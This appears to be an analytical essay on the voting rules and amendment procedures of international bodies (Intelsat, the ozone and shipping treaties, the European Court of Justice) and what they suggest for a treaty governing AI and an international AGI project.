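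The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American share as 61.0%, though Forethought gives it as 60.1%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and fifteen smaller participants the remaining 18.4%. The negotiators based the shares on estimates of international telephone traffic, in which they included American calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. New members could take no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

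The governing committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 others. If all the Europeans opposed a budget, it would fail at first, because Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. After sixty days, however, the requirement for budgets and some of the other listed decisions dropped to 8.5, so those three countries' votes would then be enough. The Europeans could block the budget permanently only if at least one of the three joined them.

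COMSAT both cast the American votes and managed the network. It needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000, and that approval was one of the fourteen decisions that required allied votes.

For their money, members got satellite service, a return on their capital and free use of inventions made under the network's contracts. Their companies also got a share of the work, roughly in proportion to investment, if their bids matched the others on quality, price and timing. The first satellite went up in April 1965. The network covered the globe in 1969, two years after the agreement's target but in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought notes that the committee made most decisions unanimously. This may mean that the allies had more influence than their votes gave them, or that they saw little point in opposing a member that could outvote them.

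### Why the United States accepted less

The interim agreement included a promise to negotiate a permanent one. The committee had to report on the options by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The Europeans wanted this promise because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Americans accepted it because they cared most about the early choices. They wanted and got satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. They also tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

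The American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that there were some 69 members by the time of the conference, and that they wanted an international organisation instead of one that the United States dominated. The United States could not easily refuse, because it needed other countries to build or host ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each state had one vote. But it could negotiate slowly, since the interim rules applied until they were replaced. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

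Votes on the new Board of Governors still followed use of the network, but Article IX of the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) capped each governor's share at 40% and divided any excess equally among the others. Decisions of substance needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. A governor with 40% could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60%, but needed three other governors to block the second. On a board of 25, for example, 22 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

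Small members gained more of a voice too. Groups of at least five from the same region could share a governor even if they used the network very little, although the number of such seats was limited. The agreement also created two assemblies with one vote per member, one for governments and one for the agencies and companies that had invested. COMSAT had handed management over to Intelsat by 1979.

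The voting formula reduced American influence more than the cap did. By 1985 COMSAT's share had fallen to 23% in an organisation of 109 members, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. Fibre-optic cables and rival satellites later took much of Intelsat's business, and the White House asked in a Clinton-era paper whether a body so close to governments should expand into new services or shrink. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

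### How much power a vote gives

A member with 40% of the votes may have much more or less than 40% of the power. One measure of power is the Banzhaf index. For each member, it counts the coalitions that have enough votes to win but would lose if that member left. The member's index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

Suppose four members, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes. The table shows which coalitions can win when a decision needs 51 votes and which can win when it needs 67.

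| Coalition | Votes | Needed members at 51 | Needed members at 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | Coalition loses |
| A, B, C | 90 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | Coalition loses |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None | A |

When a decision needs 51 votes, there are twelve marks. A has five, B and C have three each, and D has one, so their shares of power are 42, 25, 25 and 8 per cent. C is as powerful as B despite having ten fewer votes. When a decision needs 67 votes, there are ten marks, and the shares become 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. A now has a veto, because the others have only 60 votes between them. C loses more than half its power, so a small member that asks for a larger majority as protection may become weaker.

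By the same method, the United States had all the power over ordinary decisions under Intelsat's interim rules. The other members together had 39% of the votes, but each had an index of zero. The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some members are close allies or depend on each other for money. But it shows when a member's votes can never change the result.

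### A joint project to build AGI

In a 2025 report, the research organisation Forethought presents Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically relevant mental work. The report argues that such a project could be feasible if the United States began with a few allies, interim rules and weighted votes, but it does not argue that the project is desirable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively endorses such a project and includes a draft treaty, although its author did not plan to develop the idea.

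The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the chip supply. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its permission to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the training limit and do not attack members. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

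The United States would share the cost and secure its supply of chips. Its allies would have a say in a technology they might otherwise only be able to buy. They also have more bargaining power than in 1964, when the United States could build satellites without help, because American developers now depend on chips made with Dutch machines. That could make an agreement more attractive to Washington but also slow the negotiations.

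American dominance is the most obvious problem. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would again control them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition would constrain the United States, which would need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty attached to the note requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make major decisions alone.

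The list of major decisions also omits changes to the training limit, which the draft leaves to the organisation. The United States could claim that it may change the limit by simple majority, and its partners could reply that this amounts to amending the treaty, which is a major decision. The AGI draft has no equivalent of Intelsat's procedure for such disputes. Intelsat's chairman decided whether a question was one of substance, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule him.

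Forethought also proposes some physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the finished model without the consent of six founders. These measures could restrain the United States better than the voting rules, but Forethought proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible.

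The incentives for safety are also weaker than they were for satellites. Intelsat's investors were also its users, so they lost money and telephone calls when a satellite failed. Members of an AGI project would share its profits, while an accident could harm people everywhere. Those with the most invested would also have the most votes on when to release a model. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which Forethought accepts would speed up AI development. It argues that a project with no close competitors could stop for months at a dangerous moment. This is a good argument if the project has a monopoly, but China would not be a founder and might not join. Even a monopolist may be in a hurry to earn back its investment. The draft requires extensive testing but gives no independent body the power to stop a release.

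Most of the world would have very little say under Forethought's proposal. Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust" to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. Half of the equity for countries in good standing would be divided equally and half by population. Barbados would get about 0.03%, too little for a seat on the board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. Small countries could not share a seat as they could at Intelsat.

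Even if this equity carried votes, it might give its holders no influence. Suppose governments bought all the shares on sale and each of the four groups voted as a bloc. The United States would have 52 votes, the buyers 23, the other founders 15 and the countries in good standing 10. The United States could reach two-thirds with either the buyers or the other founders, so the countries in good standing could never change the result. Their Banzhaf index would be zero, compared with 60% for the United States and 20% for each of the other two groups.

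Forethought proposes replacing these interim rules within five years of AGI being built, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The same promise worked in the 1960s because the United States expected to become weaker. AGI might instead make the leading country much stronger, and Forethought recognises that the United States may then be less willing to trade away its influence. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive advantage. This is a serious gap for the other founders, because they would already have given up their own frontier training.

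### Choosing a voting rule

The cases so far suggest how the main voting rules affect a state's willingness to join, the risk of deadlock, and the risk that a few members will use the body for their own ends (capture).

| Rule | Joining | Deadlock | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Attracts small states, but powerful ones may stay out | Low with a simple majority, higher with two-thirds | A bloc of states can impose costs on others, and a rich state can try to buy support |
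| Weighted votes | Attracts powerful states, but small ones may see little point | Low if one member has a majority, higher if it needs allies | The largest members are likely to dominate |
| Unanimity | Safe for every state, since none can be outvoted | High, and higher with more members | Hard for one state to take control, but any state can demand a price for its consent |
| Veto for a few | Attracts those who get it, and others may resent it | High when the veto holders disagree | Veto holders can protect themselves and their friends |

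These rules protect only states with a vote, and in the draft superintelligence agreement only the council's two members have one.

Weighted voting looks like the most practical way to bring the United States into an AI body, but someone has to choose the weights. Telephone traffic was a reasonable choice for Intelsat because heavy users had good reason to want the network to work well. If an AI body based votes on computing power, the states with the most to lose from a limit on training would have the most votes on that limit. Weights based on population would give India and China great influence, and the United States would probably reject them. A cap like Intelsat's, with a way for many members to overrule the biggest one, might be an acceptable compromise.

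A treaty can also use different voting rules for different decisions, for instance by allowing a veto over new powers but not over enforcement. Forethought's draft applies the same two-thirds requirement to amendments and enforcement, so the United States could block both, including enforcement against itself.

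## The ozone and shipping treaties: rules that tighten without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments can tighten an existing limit with a decision that binds every party, but to restrict a new chemical they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under the shipping treaties, a new rule takes effect unless enough states object. In October 2025 the United States tried to stop governments from using this procedure for a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Governments had still not adopted the plan by December 2026.

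### A framework first, limits later

The Montreal Protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework convention like the one Huang proposes for WAICO. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe a two-step process in which a framework convention sets out loosely specified obligations and later protocols make them specific. The Vienna Convention mainly committed governments to cooperate on research and share information. It set no limit on any chemical because governments could not yet agree on one. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed on limits for eight chemicals.

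This approach lets states start working together before they settle the hardest questions, but they may never settle them. Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention on AI could prove ineffective, as many others have. They recommend a hybrid that has a wide scope but sets specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. The convention itself might include a duty to report serious incidents, for example, and leave limits on training to a protocol.

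### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the limits or deadlines for chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already covers. The parties must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as long as that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. No party has to ratify it, and a party that dislikes it can only comply or leave the treaty.

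Governments agreed to the double majority in 1990, as more developing countries were being asked to join. It replaced a rule in the 1987 text that required the support of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which let the biggest users block decisions.

Governments adopted adjustments in seven different years between 1990 and 2018, which together made the limits much stricter. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of the chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustment required them to stop by 2000, and the 1992 adjustment brought this forward to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. In 2007 governments also brought forward the phase-out of the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by about ten years for developing countries.

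The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never needed a vote on an adjustment. The double-majority rule may still have influenced the bargaining, since developed and developing countries each knew they could block a change, but its effect is hard to measure. Consensus was also easier to reach because industry found substitutes for most uses, and from 1991 a fund helped developing countries pay for them. A company barred from training a more capable AI model has no similar substitute to buy, so consensus on a lower compute threshold would probably be harder to reach.

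Amendments have been slower because each state decides for itself whether to accept a new kind of obligation. In October 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to extend the ozone treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases whose use it had encouraged. The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, but only for states that had ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

### Silence as consent

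The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 members, writes the rules for international shipping. Under its early conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. The IMO adopted amendments to its 1960 treaty on safety at sea in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Many of the governments that failed to respond may have had more urgent priorities.

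The IMO therefore introduced tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent. Under Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, for example, two-thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt a change. The responsible committee then sets a date at least ten months ahead. The change counts as accepted on that date unless objections have come from at least a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It takes effect six months later, so the process takes at least 16 months. IMO members used this procedure for a rule on collecting data about ships' fuel consumption, with 1 September 2017 as the deadline for objections.

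A single party can also opt out of a change to an annex, or declare that the change will not bind it without its express approval. But opting out may achieve little, because other governments can still apply the rule to that party's ships when they enter port.

Tacit acceptance covers changes to MARPOL's annexes, which contain the technical rules. Changes to the main articles and entirely new annexes need formal acceptance.

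| Change | Vote to adopt it | What must happen next | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | Two-thirds, with a majority of both developed and developing countries | Nothing | Every party |
| Ozone amendment | Two-thirds | States ratify it | Those that ratify |
| MARPOL annex, usual route | Two-thirds | Too few states object by the deadline | Every party that has not opted out |
| MARPOL article or new annex | Two-thirds | Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, accept it | Those that accept |

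### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 IMO members set a target of net-zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework is the plan for meeting it. According to *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026), the framework would cover the large ships responsible for 85% of the industry's emissions and set two standards for clean fuel, both rising every year. A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fee into a fund run by the IMO, and one that also missed the lower standard would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with their costs.

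American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened countries that backed the plan, but 63 delegations endorsed it. In August, four members of the US cabinet called it "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization" (Schuler 2025, *Trump Administration Rejects IMO’s “Net-Zero Framework” as Hidden Tax on Americans*). It would cost each American only about $15 a year by 2030. Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States objects less to that cost than to a tax that its own Treasury would neither collect nor spend.

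The plan was due for adoption at a special session in October 2025. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reported that the United States asked the committee, two days before the expected vote, to require explicit instead of tacit acceptance. MARPOL allows the committee to choose explicit acceptance for any change to an annex. In a treaty with 120 parties, 40 would have to object in writing to stop a change under tacit acceptance, while 41 could stop it under explicit acceptance by not responding.

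The United States and Saudi Arabia argued against tacit acceptance, the faster procedure, because members were too divided and the possible costs to trade too great. Denmark, Canada, Kenya and many others replied that the IMO had used it for over fifty years and that nobody had questioned its use for this plan until that day. The World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned that explicit acceptance could mean uncertainty lasting "years or decades". China, which had backed the plan the day before, seemed to favour explicit acceptance.

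Both sides had reasonable arguments. The plan was formally a new chapter in MARPOL's existing annex on air pollution, so tacit acceptance was the normal procedure. But if its supporters had put the same rules in a new annex, MARPOL would have required explicit acceptance. BIMCO (2025), a shipping industry body, valued the certainty that tacit acceptance gives shipowners, but also pointed out that the plan was "not a small adjustment to MARPOL". The plan included a fund to collect and distribute money, which goes well beyond a technical standard.

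On 17 October, members approved a Saudi motion to postpone adoption of the plan for a year, after the United States had threatened supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The motion passed by a simple majority, but adoption needed two-thirds, so the plan would almost certainly have failed if members had voted on it that day. Tacit acceptance could not have brought it into force, because that procedure begins only after adoption.

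The United States continued to oppose the procedure. In February 2026 a US transport official warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it took decisions without explicit acceptance (The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026). In a formal submission, the United States then demanded explicit acceptance for any replacement and ruled out levies, penalties and funds run by the IMO (Ship & Bunker's *US Calls for Mandatory Phaseout of EU ETS in Formal IMO Submission*). Agreeing to explicit acceptance, the slower procedure, would therefore not have been enough to win American support.

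Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reported that at the next regular session, in the spring, 59 countries backed the plan as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it. That was an improvement for the supporters, but adoption would have needed 74 votes if those 110 countries had voted on it.

The talks ended on 4 December 2026 with a three-page outline and no legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Members did not resume the special session. The outline replaces the two standards with a single standard that would split at an unspecified later date. It also lets shipping companies that miss the target invest in clean projects instead of paying into a fund. Because those investments might earn a return, companies could in effect profit from missing their targets, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked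 UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Members will meet again in April and October 2027, and no charge on emissions can begin before 2029. Tuvalu has said it may go to the International Court of Justice.

### A vote on a compute threshold

An AI treaty could use the ozone treaty's double majority with a different pair of groups. Suppose 12 of its 120 members host data centres able to train the most capable models. Lowering the treaty's compute threshold would need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the hosts and a majority of the other states. If every member votes, that means at least 80 votes, with at least 7 from the 12 hosts and 55 from the 108 others.

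| Hosts in favour | Others in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 84 | Fails, two hosts short |
| 7 | 72 | 79 | Fails, one vote short overall |
| 7 | 73 | 80 | Passes |
| 12 | 67 | 79 | Fails, one vote short overall |

Six hosts could vote down the change, although they are only 5% of the members. They might well do so, since a lower threshold would mostly restrict companies on their own territory. But a limit that most of the hosts rejected would be very hard to enforce. The United States and China could each block a change alone under the draft superintelligence agreement, but under this rule they would need four more hosts even if they voted together. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, and its conduct at the IMO suggests that it would.

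Requiring a separate majority of the other states gives them no extra protection here. Even if all 12 hosts vote in favour, a change needs 68 votes from other states to reach 80, more than the 55 needed for a majority of those states. The separate majority would matter if hosts made up at least a third of the members, or if the treaty required only a simple majority overall.

The treaty would also need a clear test of who counts as a host. If a small data centre were enough to qualify, a government that wanted to block changes could help its allies build them. A better test would be the amount of computing power that inspectors have confirmed, with the list of hosts updated on fixed dates.

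### Which AI rules belong in an annex

Fast procedures suit numbers that quickly become outdated and that officials can set from technical evidence. Examples include the compute threshold, the size of chip cluster that owners must register, and how often they must report. Members could put these numbers in an annex and update them without amending the treaty's articles.

Even 16 months may be too long. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the day of the vote would take about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP when the new limit began. The ozone treaty's six months would be a better starting point. An AI treaty should also avoid MARPOL's right to opt out. A ship from a state that has opted out must still visit foreign ports, where other states can enforce the rules, but a developer in such a state could train a dangerous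 model entirely within its borders.

New prohibitions, such as a ban on a type of research, need an amendment that each state can accept or refuse. So do new powers, such as entering private homes, charging fees or ordering a company to stop training, because they would change what members had agreed to, as the shipping fund would. Some states would stay outside such an amendment, at least for a while, as the United States did with the Kigali Amendment. Whether states can legitimately agree in advance to be bound by later changes is a separate question.

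Lowering a numerical threshold can amount to a new prohibition. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP stops only very large training runs, but one of 10¹⁸ would stop much ordinary research. The treaty could therefore set a minimum threshold that only an amendment could lower, and limit how far one decision can move the threshold.

A treaty also needs a rule for raising the threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and make a future agency "responsible for adjusting" that limit. The ban could end if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The draft sets no voting rule for either decision. Lowering the limit too far would cost money and delay useful research, but members could reverse it at the next meeting. If the ban ended too early, they might be unable to reverse that decision, so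 ending the ban should require at least as large a majority as tightening it.

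## The European Court of Justice and the mandate for ever closer union

Under the ozone and shipping treaties, governments vote on each change. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, became much more powerful without a vote. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice, whose job was to interpret the treaty, ruled that private parties could enforce parts of it in national courts and that the treaty prevailed over national laws, though the text stated neither rule. Most national courts came to accept both, but several have claimed the right to decide when the EU, including its court, has exceeded its powers.

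### A Dutch import duty

In September 1960 the transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical, ureaformaldehyde, from West Germany into the Netherlands and had to pay a duty of 8%. The company said the duty had been 3% when the treaty took effect in 1958. Article 12 of the treaty prohibited member states from raising customs duties on each other's goods. A Dutch customs tribunal asked the European Court whether a private company could rely on that article.

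Articles 169 and 170 of the treaty already allowed the Commission, the EEC's executive, or another member state to take a state that breached the treaty to the European Court. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), the Netherlands, Belgium and West Germany, half of the six members, argued that Article 12 placed obligations only on states. The Dutch government warned that a different answer would upset the system the treaty was intended to create and might make states less willing to cooperate. The court's adviser, Advocate-General Karl Roemer, also thought the article imposed a duty only on states.

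The judges disagreed. They said they had to consider "the spirit, the general scheme and the wording" of the treaty, and took them in that order. The treaty aimed to create a common market, which directly concerned the people trading in it, so the judges concluded that the treaty was more than a set of promises between governments. They found support in the preamble, which mentioned peoples as well as governments, and in the powers of institutions whose decisions affected citizens. Because Article 177 let national courts ask the European Court what the treaty meant, the judges inferred that states had accepted that people could rely on it in those courts. They described the EEC as "a new legal order of international law", for whose benefit states had limited their sovereign rights, "albeit within limited fields".

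The judges turned to the wording of Article 12 only after this. It was a clear and unconditional prohibition, and no state needed to pass a law to carry it out, so a company could enforce it. Lawyers call this principle direct effect. The judges were also concerned, on practical grounds, that the Commission or another government might act too late, whereas companies and citizens protecting their own rights would add many more supervisors. The Dutch tribunal still had to decide whether the customs duty had risen.

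Direct effect would make a big difference to an AI treaty. Suppose members promised to prevent training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and one government ignored a larger run on its territory. Other governments might say nothing for diplomatic reasons, just as no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. With direct effect, a local campaign group might be able to sue that government in a national court.

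### An unpaid electricity bill

Italy nationalised its electricity industry in December 1962. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in an affected company, disputed a bill from the new state supplier, ENEL, and argued before a Milan court that the nationalisation broke the EEC treaty. The Italian government replied that the court had to apply Italian law and that its questions to the European Court were "absolutely inadmissible". Italy's constitutional court had taken a similar view in March 1964, reasoning that Italy had approved the treaty by an ordinary statute, so a later statute could override it.

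The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964). It held that the treaty, unlike ordinary treaties, had created its own legal system, which national courts had to apply. The court reasoned that if each state could escape an obligation by passing a law, the treaty's force would vary from country to country and its obligations would be "merely contingent". The treaty also contained procedures for states that wanted permission to depart from a rule, which would be unnecessary if they could do so by passing an ordinary law. The court concluded that no domestic law, "however framed", could override the treaty, a principle now known as primacy. In 1970 it confirmed that this included national constitutions.

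The ruling did not settle Costa's own dispute. Only two of the four articles he relied on, those on freedom of establishment and state monopolies, had direct effect, and the Milan court still had to decide whether Italy had broken the rule on monopolies (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Costa v Enel judgment*, 2024).

The judges drew several inferences from the text in these two cases, and most of them are open to objection.

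| Treaty text | What the judges inferred | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 prohibited states from raising duties | Importers could enforce the prohibition | The article mentioned only states |
| The preamble mentioned peoples | The treaty was more than a bargain between governments | A preamble sets out aims and seldom creates rights |
| Article 177 let national courts refer questions | People could rely on the treaty in those courts | Courts needed this procedure anyway for regulations, the EEC's own laws |
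| Article 189 made regulations binding and directly applicable | EEC law prevailed over later national laws | Costa relied on treaty articles, not on a regulation |
| The treaty had no end date | States had permanently limited their sovereign rights | Many ordinary treaties have no end date |

The argument from consequences is stronger than any of these. A common market would not last long if each government could quietly bring back its old duties. But this shows only that the EEC needed such rules, and three of its six governments had just told the judges they had not agreed to direct effect.

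### What "ever closer union" added

In the preamble to the EEC treaty, the six governments declared that they wanted to begin building "an ever-closer union among the peoples of Europe" (quoted in Ragnhild Scott, *What is an 'ever-closer union'?*, 2016). This is the best-known example of a gradual mandate, though it is vague. Donnelly, in *Ever closer union neither a goal nor an aspiration but a process* (2016), reads the phrase as describing states sharing their sovereignty in small steps.

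In its two founding judgments, the court relied mainly on the aim of creating a common market and did not quote the phrase "ever closer union". In *Van Gend en Loos* the judges took only the word "peoples" from the preamble, and in *Costa* they referred to the treaty's "spirit". An aim that sounds purely economic can therefore enlarge a court's reach at least as much as a political one.

The phrase remained rare in later cases. It appeared in 57 of 29,969 rulings, or about one in 500, according to *Ever Closer Union* (Glendinning and Dunin-Wąsowicz, 2016), a report on a hearing at the London School of Economics. Participants thought that the judges would most likely have decided those 57 cases the same way without it. According to Vocal Europe's *Exempting Britain from ever closer union*, the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill similarly argues that the phrase was "of no material significance"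 in most of them. Gunnar Beck objects to counting only exact quotations and would include references to the "spirit" of the treaties. A House of Commons briefing found 554 more cases in which the judges mentioned closer union or its spirit. Beck's method would include *Van Gend en Loos*, which an exact search would miss. But a judge can mention the spirit of a treaty without having political union in mind, so the larger count probably overstates the phrase's influence.

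British politicians took the phrase "ever closer union" more seriously than most lawyers did. In 2002 a House of Commons committee called for its removal from the treaties (European Sources Online, *MPs bridle at references to an 'ever-closer' EU*). By 2016 the United Kingdom had signed up to it at least six times (Full Fact, *Explaining the EU deal*). In February 2016 Prime Minister David Cameron negotiated an exemption, under which Britain was "not committed to further political integration into the European Union". An earlier draft would have defined the phrase for all members as trust and understanding among peoples, not political integration. The final text left it undefined and added that the treaties did not compel all members to aim for a common destination.

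The exemption would have changed little in law. The phrase gives the EU no powers and does not require it to keep expanding, according to Full Fact's *Renegotiating "ever closer union"*. EU law would still have prevailed over British law. The deal was to take effect only if Britain stayed in the EU, so it lapsed when voters chose to leave that June.

### The defence from later treaties

Defenders of the two judgments point to what governments did afterwards. Of today's 27 member states, 21 joined after *Costa* and could read both rulings before they signed. Existing members negotiated five major treaty revisions between 1986 and 2007 without reversing either ruling. When they adopted the Lisbon Treaty in 2007, they attached a declaration recalling that EU law has primacy under the European Court's settled case law. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Precedence of European law*, calls primacy a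 cornerstone of EU law even though it is not in the treaty.

This is good evidence that governments accepted direct effect and at least the ordinary form of primacy, but weaker evidence that they gave the European Court the last word on the EU's powers. A proposed EU constitution, signed in 2004, would have put primacy into an article, but after French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution, governments moved the principle to a declaration. Governments also could not easily have reversed a ruling they disliked, since a treaty change needs every member's agreement.

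By the time governments ratified the Lisbon Treaty, the German Constitutional Court had been saying for over a decade that its acceptance of EU law had limits. If ratification endorsed the case law that governments knew about, national courts can argue that it endorsed their reservations too.

### The written limits

On paper, the current treaties limit the EU's powers fairly strictly. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the principle of conferral, under which member states keep every power they have not given to the EU. Even when the EU has a power, the same article restricts how it uses it. The EU must respect subsidiarity, which leaves tasks to member states if they can do them well enough, and proportionality, which prohibits it from going further than necessary.

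Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the flexibility clause, partly relaxes this limit. It lets the Council adopt suitable measures when the EU needs to act to achieve one of its objectives, within the policies the treaties define, but lacks a specific power to do so. The clause is a written substitute for some implied powers, but the Commission must propose the measure, every government in the Council must agree and the European Parliament must consent. From the 1970s, the EEC used an earlier version of the clause to pass environmental laws before its treaty mentioned the environment.

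The European Court limited the clause in 1996, when it advised that the Community could not use it to join the European Convention on Human Rights because a constitutional change that large needed a treaty amendment. Governments repeated this principle in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty. A second declaration ties the clause to objectives listed in Article 3, which do not include "ever closer union".

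An AI treaty could copy the clause to cover unforeseen gaps, such as a new way to train models that falls outside the definition of a training run. Requiring unanimity would protect each member but might prevent the body from acting in time. Such a clause also only controls growth in the body's powers through legislation. *Van Gend en Loos* needed no proposal or vote by governments, because the judges presented the ruling as an interpretation of the treaty states had already signed.

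### The German conditions

Germans who opposed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and planned its single currency, challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court. In October 1993 the court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty, on conditions. It reasoned that Germans exercise power by electing their parliament, the Bundestag, and that their votes lose value if the Bundestag gives away powers it cannot define in advance. The court therefore required the transferred powers and the planned programme of integration to be sufficiently definite. If EU institutions later developed the treaty in a way that the German statute approving it did not cover, the resulting acts would not bind Germany. The judges warned in particular against interpretations that in effect extended the treaty.

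The draft superintelligence agreement would have trouble meeting such a standard. A compute threshold that officials can move within a stated range is reasonably definite, but a prohibition on "dangerous AI activities", which the technical body can help to redefine, is much less so.

In June 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted the Lisbon Treaty but struck down an accompanying law because it gave parliament too little influence. The government could no longer agree to a use of the flexibility clause until both chambers had passed a law approving it. Since the Council must be unanimous, the German parliament could in effect veto any use of the clause by the EU. The court also ruled that Germany could not give the EU the power to decide the extent of its own powers.

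A year later, in *Honeywell*, the German court made its power to review EU acts much harder to use. The case concerned *Mangold*, a 2005 ruling in which the European Court found an unwritten principle against age discrimination in EU law. It had told German courts to ignore a German law that made it easier to hire older workers on temporary contracts. Honeywell, an employer that lost a case as a result, argued that the European Court had exceeded its powers. The German court disagreed. It would declare an EU act ultra vires only if the act was a manifest breach that significantly shifted the balance of powers against the member states. It would also give the European Court a chance to rule first and allow it some margin for error. One judge dissented because he thought these conditions were too demanding.

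In 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court refused to apply the same unwritten principle in a dispute between private parties, because Denmark had not agreed to it in the law by which it joined the EU. A worker's protection therefore depended partly on which national court examined the EU's powers, the kind of variation the judges in *Costa* had feared. The tolerance in *Honeywell* reduces that risk, but it also lets smaller excesses of power stand and perhaps accumulate.

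### The bond-buying case

In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a large programme of buying government bonds to raise inflation towards its target. Several Germans complained that it went beyond monetary policy. The German Constitutional Court referred the question to the European Court, which approved the programme in December 2018.

On 5 May 2020 the German judges rejected that answer by seven votes to one, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). They found the European Court's review of proportionality "not comprehensible" and that part of its judgment beyond its powers (ultra vires), according to the University of Milan's summary. Verfassungsblog's *A Matter of Principle* (2021) notes that the German court had never before rejected a European Court ruling in this way. The judges also faulted the German government and parliament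 for failing to challenge the ECB, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). They wanted evidence that the ECB had weighed its monetary aim against effects on savers, house prices and public debt.

Under Article 5, proportionality governs how the EU uses a power, so a poor assessment does not obviously mean that the EU lacked the power. The German court replied that the two questions were linked in this case, because the EU controls monetary policy for the euro area while member states keep most of economic policy, and any large bond purchase affects both. Without a serious proportionality test, the ECB could label almost any measure monetary policy. The concern is reasonable, but it is hard to see how a breach can be "manifest" when the European Court and one of the eight German judges saw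 none.

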